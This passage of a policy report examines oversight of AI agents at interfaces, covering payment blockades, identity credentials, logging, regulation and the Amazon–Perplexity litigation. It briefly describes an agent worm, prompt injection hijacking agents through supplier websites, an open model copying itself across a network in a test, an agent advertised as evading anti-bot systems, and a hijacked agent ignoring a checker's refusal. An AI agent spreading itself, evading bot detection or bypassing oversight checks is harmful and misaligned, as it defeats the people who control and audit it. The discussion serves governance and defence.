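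**Rate limits** slow the worm. Suppose each infected agent infects nine others every hour. One infected agent becomes 10 after an hour and 10,000 after four hours. If a limit on messages means each agent can infect only one other per hour, only 16 agents are infected after four hours, and the worm needs more than 13 hours to reach 10,000. The extra nine hours could give somebody time to notice and close the channel. But a rate limit does not prevent a single harmful action, such as a transfer that empties a bank account.

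**An audit** comes too late to protect the worm's first victims, but it can establish where the worm started and whether an operator ignored warnings. That may deter carelessness if the operator is identifiable and has something to lose. Audits are more valuable for harm that no single request reveals. *Visibility into AI Agents* gives the example of hiring, where the worst effects of using agents may be visible only when somebody examines many companies together.

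### What happened when banks refused spammers

Earlier efforts against internet crime offer a partial test of whether refusing service works. Spammers needed web addresses, servers, suppliers and a way to take payment. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues tried to find which of these would be hardest to replace. They collected almost a billion web links from spam sent between August and October 2010, and bought medicines, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software from the advertised sites.

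Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods. Banks were also hard to replace. A spammer could buy a new web address for under a dollar and rent a new server almost immediately, but a new merchant account, which lets a seller accept cards, took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks would knowingly accept spammers as customers.

Companies whose products the sites were copying then began to use this weakness. They made test purchases to identify a seller's bank and complained to the card network, which could fine the bank if it didn't act. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 counterfeit-software programmes over two years. Each programme handled payments for many websites. In nearly every case, the seller stopped using the merchant account within 30 days of a complaint. The researchers then recorded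 what happened when they next tried to buy something from that programme:

| Next purchase | Pharmacies, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacies, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

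Complaints usually made sellers change banks rather than close. Purchases from pharmacies stopped working slightly less often after a complaint than after an account disappeared for other reasons. The numbers are small, and some sellers may have refused the researchers' orders because they suspected a test.

Changing banks was still expensive. Banks commonly held back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months, and a seller that lost its account often lost that money too. Savage (2013) estimated profit in this trade at about 16% of revenue, so the seller could lose more than half of its profit for those months.

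The campaign against counterfeit software succeeded because one large software maker pursued every programme, then went after each new account that a programme opened. Members of a Russian-language forum reported that all the software programmes had closed, but two survived by removing that company's products and continuing to sell counterfeits of other brands. Complaints against pharmacies were less thorough, and the pharmacies had more money and experience.

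Sellers also learned to avoid detection. About 10% of pharmacy payments carried a false business category in 2010, but nearly 70% did by the last two months of the study. One software seller took payments through a Spanish car-rental agency's account. Some pharmacies demanded identity documents to screen out test buyers, but this also drove away real customers. One advertiser reported that only about 10% of orders were still being completed. By 2016, dishonest payment processors were sharing blacklists of suspected test buyers (McCoy, 2016).

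The International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition, an industry body, says its complaints programme has closed more than 5,000 merchant accounts, affecting over 200,000 websites (IACC's *RogueBlock*). Some of the sellers presumably opened new accounts.

A later campaign against websites that sell cyberattacks had similar results. For *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015), researchers reported the PayPal accounts of 23 such sites. The share of time that the sites couldn't take PayPal rose from 20% to 63%. Seven closed, and most of the others turned to alternatives such as Bitcoin. But *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017), which examined the leaked records of one attack seller, found that customers who had used regulated payments were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin.

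These campaigns show that refusing service can do serious damage when there are few substitutes and somebody keeps up the pressure. Agent interfaces have the advantage of speed, because a service can refuse an agent's request before it takes effect, whereas a complaint could take weeks to close a merchant account.

In other ways, agents could be harder to stop. Spammers needed ordinary shoppers, who preferred to pay by card, but an attacker using agents may not need customers at all. An agent can also switch to an unfamiliar payment system without a human shopper's reluctance. And the payment campaigns worked by making crime unprofitable, which wouldn't deter somebody who released a worm to cause disruption.

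Hadfield and colleagues warn that agents shut out of ordinary payment systems might turn to cryptocurrency, which has less oversight. They suggest that developers train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person explicitly approves it. That could prevent some accidents, but it depends on training, and the case for overseeing interfaces assumes that training may fail.

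## The case against concentrating control at these points

The campaigns against spammers worked because a few companies could cut off a seller without waiting for a court. Critics of oversight at agent interfaces distrust that power, worry about what these control points would record, and doubt that a certified agent would be safer than an uncertified one.

### What the logs would contain

Suppose a woman's agent books a flight, moves a clinic appointment, pays a deposit to a divorce lawyer and asks her bank about a loan. Without an agent, the airline, clinic, lawyer and bank would each know about only their own part. If every request goes through one gateway, its operator can keep a record of all four. If the agent presented the same ID everywhere, the four organisations could also match their records with each other.

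Safety checks could expose even more, because a certifier might ask for an agent's instructions and the data it draws on, which for a personal agent can include information about its user's health, money and relationships. Chan warns in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* that monitoring systems could enable surveillance or leak an agent's activities to attackers.

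Defenders of identification can reply that it may reduce what users disclose. NIST's *Back to the Future* reports that people commonly give agents their own passwords. A password gives an agent access to the whole account, but a separate credential could let it move an appointment without access to the user's medical file.

A gateway could also log less, keeping only the time, the tool's name and a hash of the inputs, which is a short code computed from them. An investigator who later got the inputs from the user could check them against the hash. But some inputs are easy to guess. With 500 airports and a year of dates, there are only about 91 million possible one-way searches, and an ordinary computer could hash them all in minutes. Adding a secret random value to each hash prevents this, as long as the gateway's operator doesn't retain the value. The log would still include the tool's name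 and the time, so it would still reveal the call to a divorce lawyer.

The agent's developer often sees all of this anyway, unless the model runs on the user's own computer. The gateway's log is an extra copy that somebody else can leak, sell or hand over, and the risk depends largely on how long the operator keeps it.

### Favouritism and tolls

A company that controls access could use that control against competitors. Chan's examples include a service that allows more requests from its preferred agents and an anti-bot filter that secretly exempts some agents.

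Cloudflare decides which bots count as verified on the sites it protects, and it also sells hosting and software to companies that build agents. It could therefore profit by making access easier for its own customers, though Chan considers it unclear whether such favouritism will arise.

Card networks have fewer competitors. The US Department of Justice sued Visa in September 2024 for allegedly monopolising debit payments, and put its share of US debit transactions at more than 60%. Visa disputes the claim. A network in that position could charge developers for the vetting that gets their agents recognised, or delay approval of agents that use a rival payment system.

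Model developers choose which services to list in their agents' directories and which companies may build on their models. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with a few days' notice, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding company. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI.

Defenders of concentrated control reply that customers often want a gatekeeper. A small publisher can't write its own bot filter, and Cloudflare's customers can adjust the filter's settings or leave. Governments can also regulate gatekeepers without removing them. In 2015 the EU capped the fees that banks collect on consumer card payments at 0.2% for debit cards and 0.3% for credit cards.

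This reply is more convincing for traffic filters than for card networks, because a shop that stops accepting Visa loses customers. Regulation is also slow. The EU capped card fees eight years after the European Commission ruled against Mastercard's, and a start-up whose agent can't get into shops may fail within months.

It can also be hard to tell whether a company is protecting itself or excluding a competitor. In November 2025, Amazon, which has its own shopping assistant, sued Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon's site without identifying itself. Amazon had a legitimate interest in knowing which visitors were software, but it also stood to benefit commercially from keeping a competitor out.

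### The payment blockade of WikiLeaks

On 28 November 2010, WikiLeaks began publishing confidential US diplomatic cables. Senator Joe Lieberman urged companies to stop serving it, and Amazon removed it from its servers on 1 December. PayPal, Mastercard, Visa and Bank of America stopped handling its donations by the end of December. No court had ordered them to. PayPal cited its terms of use, and one of its executives pointed to a State Department letter telling WikiLeaks that holding the documents was illegal.

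In January 2011 the US Treasury said it lacked the evidence to sanction WikiLeaks, but the payment blockade continued. WikiLeaks claimed it lost 95% of its revenue. In April 2013, more than two years after the blockade began, Iceland's Supreme Court ordered Visa's local partner to resume processing donations to WikiLeaks.

Control over agents could make such pressure less visible. A card network could refuse agents' donations to one group while allowing all their other payments, and a donor's agent might report only that the payment had failed. A government could identify people who had contacted a newspaper by getting their agents' IDs from a gateway's log and the users' names from a registry.

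Defenders can answer that states need some way to stop payments to fraudsters and terrorists, and that banks already provide one. On this view, fair procedure protects against abuse, through safeguards such as a judge's written order, notice to the person affected and a right to appeal. US courts have put some limits on informal pressure from officials. In 2015 a federal appeals court barred an Illinois sheriff from threatening Visa and Mastercard over their dealings with the advertising site Backpage. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech.

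These rulings might not have helped WikiLeaks. Officials may still try to persuade companies, and a nervous company may comply before anyone threatens it. In countries without independent courts, procedure offers little protection.

### When a seal is a bad sign

Certificates for agents could go wrong the way certificates for websites did. TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites could display to reassure visitors. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared TRUSTe's members with other sites among roughly half a million of the most popular, and did the same for a competing seal, BBBOnLine. The safety data came from SiteAdvisor, whose software signed up to sites with fresh email addresses to count the spam and installed their downloads to look for spyware.

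| Seal | Certified sites | Untrustworthy certified sites | Share untrustworthy, with seal | Share untrustworthy, without seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy),

which means that trustworthy sites get it more often than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal failed this test, since 0.17% of trustworthy sites had it, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones.

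Edelman attributes the result to adverse selection. Untrustworthy sites have a strong reason to want a seal, and a lax certifier gives them one. TRUSTe took fees from the sites it certified and relied largely on the sites' own accounts of their practices. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. It concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

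TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants failed on average and that every successful one had to make changes first. The comparison is also imperfect because TRUSTe's rules covered privacy while SiteAdvisor tested for spam and spyware, so a site could follow the rules and still fail the tests. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argues that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. His doubts about enforcement gained support in 2014, when TRUSTe settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised.

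The good result for BBBOnLine, which examined applicants more closely, is weak evidence for certification because it depends on just three bad sites. Among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, the estimated effect of its seal was negative, though not statistically significant. Careful checking was also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates when it closed the scheme to new applicants. Agents will be far more numerous and can change overnight.

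Edelman suggests publishing the complaints that certifiers receive and making certifiers liable for negligent approvals. For agents, it would also help to certify only narrow claims that someone else can test, such as a $120 limit on a payment token.

### Designs that reveal less

Users get some protection if an intermediary holds the names behind agents' identifiers and reveals them only in response to a lawful request. Chan and colleagues compare this to internet providers, which can give a customer's details to criminal investigators. But the intermediary's records become a target for thieves and governments. Splitting the records between two organisations, so that neither can name a user alone, would reduce that risk but slow investigations.

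Another design proves that a real person stands behind an agent without recording who it is. Chan and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Adler and others for "personhood credentials". In outline, they could work like this:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. It then signs a credential tied to a secret number on the person's phone.
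2. When the person's agent signs up to a website, the phone combines the secret number with the site's name to compute a pseudonym. The same person always gets the same pseudonym on that site.
3. The phone also produces a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential. The proof doesn't reveal which one.
4. The site accepts one account per pseudonym and can ban a pseudonym that misbehaves.

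One person can't pose as a thousand people on the same site, and two sites can't match their users by comparing pseudonyms. But nobody can use the proof to find a scammer, and people can sell or lend their credentials. The design is therefore better suited to a review site that wants to stop fake accounts than to a bank that may need to recover money.

Open standards address favouritism more than privacy. If bodies such as the IETF and the W3C write the rules in public, competitors can object to a draft and build their own versions. But an open standard doesn't guarantee access, since a site can still refuse a request that is correctly signed under Web Bot Auth.

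### Who should run the control points

Chan expects private companies to build most of this infrastructure because there is demand for it. Users prefer agents they can control, so developers will provide spending limits and undo functions. Websites want to admit useful agents and keep out spam, so they will pay for ways to tell agents apart.

Chan finds that only one task clearly needs the state, which is providing a way to check official IDs. If a company's agent presents such an ID to a new supplier, the supplier could check it with, for example, a public key from the government that issued it.

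Companies have less reason to guard against systemic risk, because few customers consider it when choosing an agent. If many firms use the same agent to manage their stock, one hidden instruction on a supplier's website could hijack all their agents at once. Companies could pool anonymised data to spot such failures, but they may be reluctant to share it with competitors.

For now, Chan wants governments to monitor systemic risk and three properties of private infrastructure: security, neutrality between agents, and interoperability (whether different companies' systems work together). Consumer agencies could test new products. One simple way to test neutrality is to send the same requests from a gatekeeper's own agent and from a competitor's, then compare the refusals and delays. If problems appeared, governments could regulate companies, bring them together to agree on standards, or set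 up trusted institutions. Chan warns that governments may lack the skills to build such systems themselves, and that people may avoid state-built ones for fear of surveillance.

Others want public duties now. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that every agent doing anything consequential should have to be on a register that links it to a legally responsible person or company, much as cars and ships are. They give several reasons for acting early:

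- An agent registered late has no record of who authorised its earlier actions.
- The more agents are registered, the more easily services can refuse the rest.
- Without clear rules, an operator may escape liability by failing to control its agent, because under agency law a principal's liability can depend on how much control it had.

In a simplified test by Anthropic, an openly available model copied itself to all eight computers on a network in four of five trials. Blycha and colleagues accept that a register wouldn't stop such a model from breaking into computers, but services that checked the register could refuse to deal with the model.

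The proposed register would be independent of AI companies and keep names out of the public record. Even so, compulsory registration would make the critics' fears about privacy and state power more serious, because one system would link everyone's agents to their owners. The proposal is also untested, and Nooriam, the company developing its protocols, would benefit from their adoption.

Chan's position also has a weakness, since his own examples suggest that waiting for evidence can mean waiting for a disaster. He notes that the US created its council for monitoring financial risk only after the 2008 crisis and standardised emergency trading halts only after the 1987 crash. Large gatekeepers could be required sooner to publish their reasons for refusing agents, offer an appeal, and delete logs after a fixed period, none of which requires a register of users.

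### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on developers, which it calls providers, and on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work. Its logging rule applies only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment. Developers must build these systems to record events automatically, and both must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

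These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For high-risk systems inside products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, according to the trade body Leaseurope.

Developers of stand-alone high-risk systems must also register them in an EU database. Blycha and colleagues point out that registration doesn't control what a system does once it is running, and that most agents probably fall outside the high-risk category. An agent that books flights, for example, would normally need neither the logs nor the registration.

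The Act's disclosure duties started earlier, on 2 August 2026. Developers must make sure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. Neither duty requires an agent to identify itself to a website. For example, a hotel receptionist who receives a message from an agent should learn that it is an AI system, but the Act doesn't require the agent to identify itself when it fills in the hotel's booking form.

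Other EU rules apply to the interfaces themselves. The NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires cloud companies and content-delivery networks such as Cloudflare's to keep security logs. These logs are meant to help companies detect and investigate attacks, and they don't have to record who authorised an agent. Dumbris (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Article 12 Deadline Just Moved* that the delay to the AI Act didn't change NIS2's timetable. EU data-protection law also requires anyone who logs personal data to have a lawful reason and to delete the data when it is no longer needed.

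### What the United States and other countries are doing

In the United States, NIST's work on agent identity is voluntary and at an early stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to show companies how to identify agents, limit their access, and link their actions to the people they act for. The project would build on existing standards, including OAuth and MCP. One of its open questions is how to make an agent's logs tamper-proof.

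*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the proposal drew over 600 formal responses. NIST has since published a summary of them and is still taking comments. The law firm Pillsbury notes that such initiatives aren't binding but often influence regulators' expectations and government purchasing.

The project would begin with agents inside companies and leave untrusted agents from outside for later. That postpones the harder problem, which shops, airlines and other public websites face. NIST acknowledges that consumers' agents are more difficult to identify, and describes the FIDO Alliance's work on linking them to their users as in its early phases. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a senior intelligence official, said in August 2026 that the government had no unified system across agencies for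 identifying its own agents.

A 2026 executive order on advanced AI relies mostly on voluntary measures. According to Blycha and colleagues, it addresses deployed agents' conduct only through existing criminal law. California is testing developers' responsibility in court. In November 2026 it sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks by its agents, including one on Hugging Face, and accused the company of testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

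Elsewhere, governments are mostly starting from identity systems made for people and companies. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 set up a register of certified identity-checking services, but it doesn't cover agents. Singapore's Corppass lets authorised staff act for a company online, which Blycha and colleagues see as a possible model for agents. A draft law presented to Vietnam's National Assembly in October 2026 would give software an electronic identity that can be linked to its owner.

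Estonia has the most specific plan. In June 2026 its prime minister backed official "AI ID codes", which would let a person or company give an agent limited powers, such as viewing data or preparing a payment up to a set amount (Estonian government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026)). This is close to the one role Chan thinks clearly belongs to the state.

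| Measure | Who has the duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU logging for high-risk AI | Developers and deployers | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU notice to people dealing with AI | Developers | In force |
| EU marking of synthetic content | Developers | In force |
| EU security logs under NIS2 | Cloud and content-delivery companies, among others | In force, through national laws |
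| Customer identity checks | Banks and other payment firms | In force in most countries |
| NIST guidance on agent identity | Nobody, because it is voluntary | In preparation |
| Vietnam's draft identity law | Not yet settled | Before the National Assembly |
| Estonia's AI ID codes | Not yet settled | Planned |

Of the firms that run interfaces for agents, payment firms have the clearest duty to verify identity. A bank must know its customer whether a person or an agent makes the payment, but an airline that opens an MCP server generally has no legal duty to find out whose agent is calling.

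## How much of what agents do the interfaces can see

Oversight at agent-facing interfaces works only if harmful activity passes through them and the records kept there are good enough to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. Banks, for example, must know who their customers are, but an agent can do a great deal without involving a bank. There is little evidence on whether either condition is met.

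### What has to pass through an interface

Some activity has to pass through a particular system, however the agent carries it out. A card purchase reaches the bank that issued the card, whether the agent used a payment token or typed the number into a web page. An agent that reads a medical file on a clinic's system has to go through the clinic's login.

Even then, the bank or clinic may not know that it is dealing with an agent. If the agent typed in the runner's card number, the bank's record of the $112 payment looks the same as one for the runner's own shopping. The bank can still enforce the $120 spending limit by applying it to every payment on the card. But to enforce a rule that treats agents differently, such as one that asks the cardholder to approve purchases made by software, it needs to know which payments agents made.

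Agent activity outside these interfaces usually still passes through a point that somebody controls. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that nearly all of its 30 products rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The few companies that host these models handle most of what the products read and write, which probably gives them higher coverage than any tool protocol. But the Index covers widely used, general-purpose products, so it can't show how much agent activity comes from software that people assemble themselves.

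Twenty of the 30 products support MCP, and six support Agent2Agent, all of them products for businesses. A product that supports a protocol can still do most of its work without it, as some agents did in the GitHub experiment by Alier Forment and colleagues.

Much of what agents do needs no interface. An agent can read a stored copy of a public page without contacting the site, and it can analyse files and run programs on its user's computer. If it uses an openly released model on a private machine, no model developer receives its requests either. Such an agent goes through an interface only when it acts on somebody else's system. Some agents and operators also deliberately avoid control points.

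| Activity | Does it pass through a control point? | What the party there may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Paying by card | Always: the issuing bank | Whether a person or an agent paid |
| Using an account behind a login | Always: the service that runs the account | Who was using the login |
| Running on a hosted model | Always: the company hosting the model | What happened after the agent sent a request elsewhere |
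| Using workplace software | Usually, if the company has a gateway | What the agent did by other routes |
| Reading public pages | Not if a copy exists | That anyone read the page |
| Running code and an open model on a private machine | No | That the agent exists |

### How many agents identify themselves

The latest edition of the Index covers 30 products available by 31 December 2025. Seven published a stable name and a list of network addresses that websites could use to recognise them. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically. For 21 products, the Index found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI.

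These figures come from public documents and correspondence with developers, not from tests, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their documentation suggests. Only 23% of the companies contacted had responded by publication, and four gave substantive comments. The Index counts each product once, however many people use it. If ChatGPT Agent made half of all agent visits, half would carry a signature, even though only one product in 30 signs its requests. The data are almost a year old, so more products may sign by now.

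Sixteen products had no clear public statement about how they treat robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or access to websites in general. One developer, Browser Use, advertises that its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity makes a browser called Comet with a built-in shopping assistant, and Amazon has been trying to keep that assistant out of its store. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes how the assistant works:

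1. A customer asks the assistant to find something on Amazon.
2. Comet, running on the customer's computer, loads the Amazon page as any browser would.
3. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. The servers send back instructions for navigating the page, which the assistant follows in the customer's browser.

According to this description, Amazon receives requests only from the customer's computer, never from Perplexity's servers. Amazon has a complete record of what happens in the customer's account, but the record doesn't directly show whether the customer or the assistant chose each click.

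In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon accounts. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out that order. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation. The judges held that the customer accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win its claim against Perplexity under the Act. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason. The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider how the Act applies to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

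The ruling is narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court as saying it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds and noted that Amazon can still set terms of service for its users. They were also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminally liable for using an agent.

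Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity in the complaint of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The case was then still undecided, and the earlier order no longer kept Comet's assistant off Amazon.

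Amazon had begun blocking another agent, Meta's Muse, the evening before. Constantin reports that Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can't see people's passwords or payment methods.

Amazon's block on Muse shows that a website can sometimes recognise and refuse an agent that doesn't identify itself, without relying on hacking law. Amazon hasn't said what share of Muse's visits it catches, and a small shop would probably catch a smaller share. Contract law is an awkward substitute for hacking law, because the people who have agreed to Amazon's terms are its own customers. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, suggests in a comment on McCarthy's article that users could face claims even if Perplexity doesn't.

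The ruling may also lead developers to prefer agents that run on the customer's computer. The decision depended on the browser running there, so an agent that contacts Amazon from its developer's servers might not get the same protection. Agents that run on the customer's computer are also harder for websites to distinguish from people.

### Who gains by identifying an agent

A website can give honest operators a reason to identify their agents by admitting identified agents to pages it closes to unknown software, or by allowing them more requests. But identification can also lead to refusal, as it did at some of the merchants that de Valois-Franklin and colleagues tested. Amazon says that shopping agents should operate openly and respect a store's decision about whether to take part, so an agent that Amazon doesn't want would have to identify itself and then be refused.

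A fraudster gains nothing from a traceable identifier, because after the first complaint websites can block the agent and the police may have a name. Identification attracts fraudsters only if it is easy to get, untraceable and rewarded with access. A website that trusted every valid signature would attract them, as TRUSTe's certification attracted untrustworthy sites. It could instead give new operators low limits until they have a good record.

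Because honest operators are more likely to identify themselves, a coverage figure for all agents can be badly misleading about the dangerous ones. Suppose agents make 10,000 bookings on a travel site, of which 100 are fraudulent. Honest agents make 90% of their bookings through the site's agent channel, and fraudulent agents make 10% of theirs there:

| | Bookings | Through the agent channel | Coverage |
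|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 9,900 | 8,910 | 90% |
| Fraudulent | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| All | 10,000 | 8,920 | 89.2% |

The site could truthfully report 89% coverage, yet checks in the channel would miss at least 90 of the 100 frauds.

Covering honest operators is still valuable because their agents also cause harm. The Index found security incidents or reported concerns for eight of its 30 products, mostly involving prompt injection in browser agents. A hijacked agent may keep using its operator's signature and usual interfaces, so a website could limit or block that operator's agents until the operator fixes the problem.

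### What one payment call reveals

Even when a call passes through a gateway, the gateway may check too little of it. Suppose the runner's agent pays for the shoes through a bank's MCP server. Leaving out the technical fields, the call could look like this:

```http
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: send_payment

{
  "amount": 11200,
  "currency": "USD",
  "recipient": "Example Running",
  "reference": "Order 5518"
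}
```

A route-level rule considers only where a request is going or which tool it calls. It might allow the agent to use `send_payment` up to ten times a minute. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, argue that this is usually the wrong level of detail, because the danger lies in the inputs. Four payments illustrate the difference:

| Payment | Rule: up to ten `send_payment` calls a minute | Rule: at most $120, only to Example Running |
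|---|---|---|
| $112 to Example Running for the right shoes | Allows | Allows |
| $400 to Example Running | Allows | Refuses |
| $112 to an unknown account | Allows | Refuses |
| $112 to Example Running for the wrong shoes | Allows | Allows |

Checking the amount and recipient would catch two of the three bad payments. Catching the third, for the wrong shoes, requires comparing the order with what the runner asked for. AP2's checkout mandate is meant for this comparison.

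A gateway can be set up to read these inputs, but whoever checks the recipient also learns whom the user is paying. Oswal and Cadeddu warn that a system that refuses every action by default can still expose too much. If an administrator makes another field visible to the checker, no additional requests are refused, so nobody is alerted to the change.

### Who acted, and what happened next

Suppose a manager, an assistant and two agents all use the manager's login at a travel site. If one of them cancels a flight, the site's log shows only that the manager's account was used. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that an agent's action under a person's credential looks the same in every later log as the person's own action.

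*Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) reports a related problem on Agentverse, a platform with more than 36,000 registered agents. Agentverse stores secrets, such as passwords and keys, per account rather than per agent, which makes it harder to separate one agent's access from another's. It also keeps logs only for a limited recent period, so the records of an incident may be gone by the time someone investigates.

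A log can also record only one call for hundreds of actions. For example, a hotel's agent might call a tool named `notify_guests` that sends 400 messages. A limit of ten calls a minute would then allow 4,000 messages a minute, and the gateway would log only ten calls. The hotel would do better to limit messages at the server that sends them. Trace identifiers could connect the original call to the 400 messages, but only if every system along the way passed them on.

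An airline could also mistake an ordinary question for an attack. If a traveller asks an agent for the cheapest weekend in Europe this summer, the agent might make 300 searches to find it.

Some harm is invisible in any one company's records. Suppose a fraudster's agent advertises a flat that the fraudster doesn't own. It copies photographs from one site, posts the advertisement on another, answers enquiries through a messaging service and collects a $400 deposit through a bank. The four companies accurately record a download, an advertisement, a conversation and a payment, none of which looks suspicious alone.

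If the agent used the same ID everywhere, the companies could combine their records, but they could also link an innocent person's clinic appointment to their divorce lawyer. A narrower arrangement would let an investigator request matching records only after a victim complains. This would come too late to protect the first deposit, but it could prevent later ones.

Information about a single agent can also be split between companies. The Index gives the example of HubSpot's Breeze, which companies use to build their own agents. HubSpot can't anticipate every use its customers will find, and the customers have no way to inspect the behaviour of the underlying model.

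Finally, the party that keeps a log could alter or delete it, and that party may be the one accused of wrongdoing, as with a mandate that the agent's provider signs. Users often have few records of their own to check the log against. Only ten of the 30 products in the Index provided detailed records of the agent's actions and reasoning. Twelve either had no usage monitoring or only told users when they reached a limit.

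### Five proposed controls

Oswal and Cadeddu propose five controls for companies that run agents: discovery, identity, governance, attestation and supply chain. They work at Aurite AI, which is developing a system based on these controls, so they have a commercial interest in the approach. Suppose a customer-support agent wants to email a summary to another company. In their design:

1. When the agent starts, a helper program obtains a credential for it that lasts a few minutes. The credential depends on facts the agent can't choose, such as where it is running.
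2. Before sending the email, the agent submits the type of action and its details to a central checker. The checker applies the company's policy and also consults a kill switch, so an administrator can stop the agent before its next action.
3. If nobody has defined a rule for that type of action, the checker refuses it. It records the names of the inputs but not their contents, and an administrator can then decide whether to add a rule.
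4. The system adds the decision to a signed log. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so a change to entry 40 would no longer match entry 41. The customer can export the log and verify it with a separate tool.

Discovery also includes looking for agents nobody registered. A scanner would compare the company's code, its running programs and the credentials it has issued, and report any mismatch, such as a program that uses a credential but doesn't appear in the code. The supply-chain control would check whether an agent's model, tool descriptions or other components had changed. Neither is connected to the live system yet.

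| Problem | Proposed remedy | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rules ignore the amount and recipient | Check the details before each action | The checker learns those details |
| Several people and agents share a login | Give each running agent its own short-lived credential | Every agent needs a helper program |
| The party concerned keeps the log | Link and sign the entries, and let the customer verify a copy | Somebody with access to both the log and the signing keys could rewrite it |
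| Nobody knows that an agent exists | Compare code, running programs and credentials | The scanner is built but not in use |
| An agent's components have changed | Check them before allowing an action | The tool is separate from the live system |

Customers can detect a rewritten log by comparing it with an older export, so they are better protected if they export often. They also need to know that no entries are missing, since a log can be incomplete even if every entry in it is genuine.

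No test results show whether these controls reduce harm. Oswal and Cadeddu say that their paper is not an evaluation and that the system runs only in a small number of private pilots. They report some of their own failures. In one, a program meant to verify records verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. An overseer who receives no alerts therefore needs to check that the monitor is working, for instance by sending it a forbidden request and making sure an alert follows.

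The controls also make each action wait for a network request, a policy check and a database entry. If the policy checker fails, every agent that depends on it stops. An agent with the controls takes several times as much code as one without them, although the company can reuse most of that code for its next agent.

In the email example, the checker only returns a decision to the agent, so a hijacked agent with another way to send email could presumably ignore a refusal. The company would also have to close off other routes. The log records decisions, so it can prove that the checker allowed an email but not that anyone received it. It also covers only one company's system, so it wouldn't help much with the false flat advertisement, where the evidence belongs to four companies.

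### How much coverage different harms require

For some harms, one well-placed control is enough, even when coverage across the web is low. A bank that processes every payment from the runner's account can enforce a $120 limit even if it handles no other agent's money. A website can limit an operator's agents when they malfunction if that operator signs its requests, even if no other operator does.

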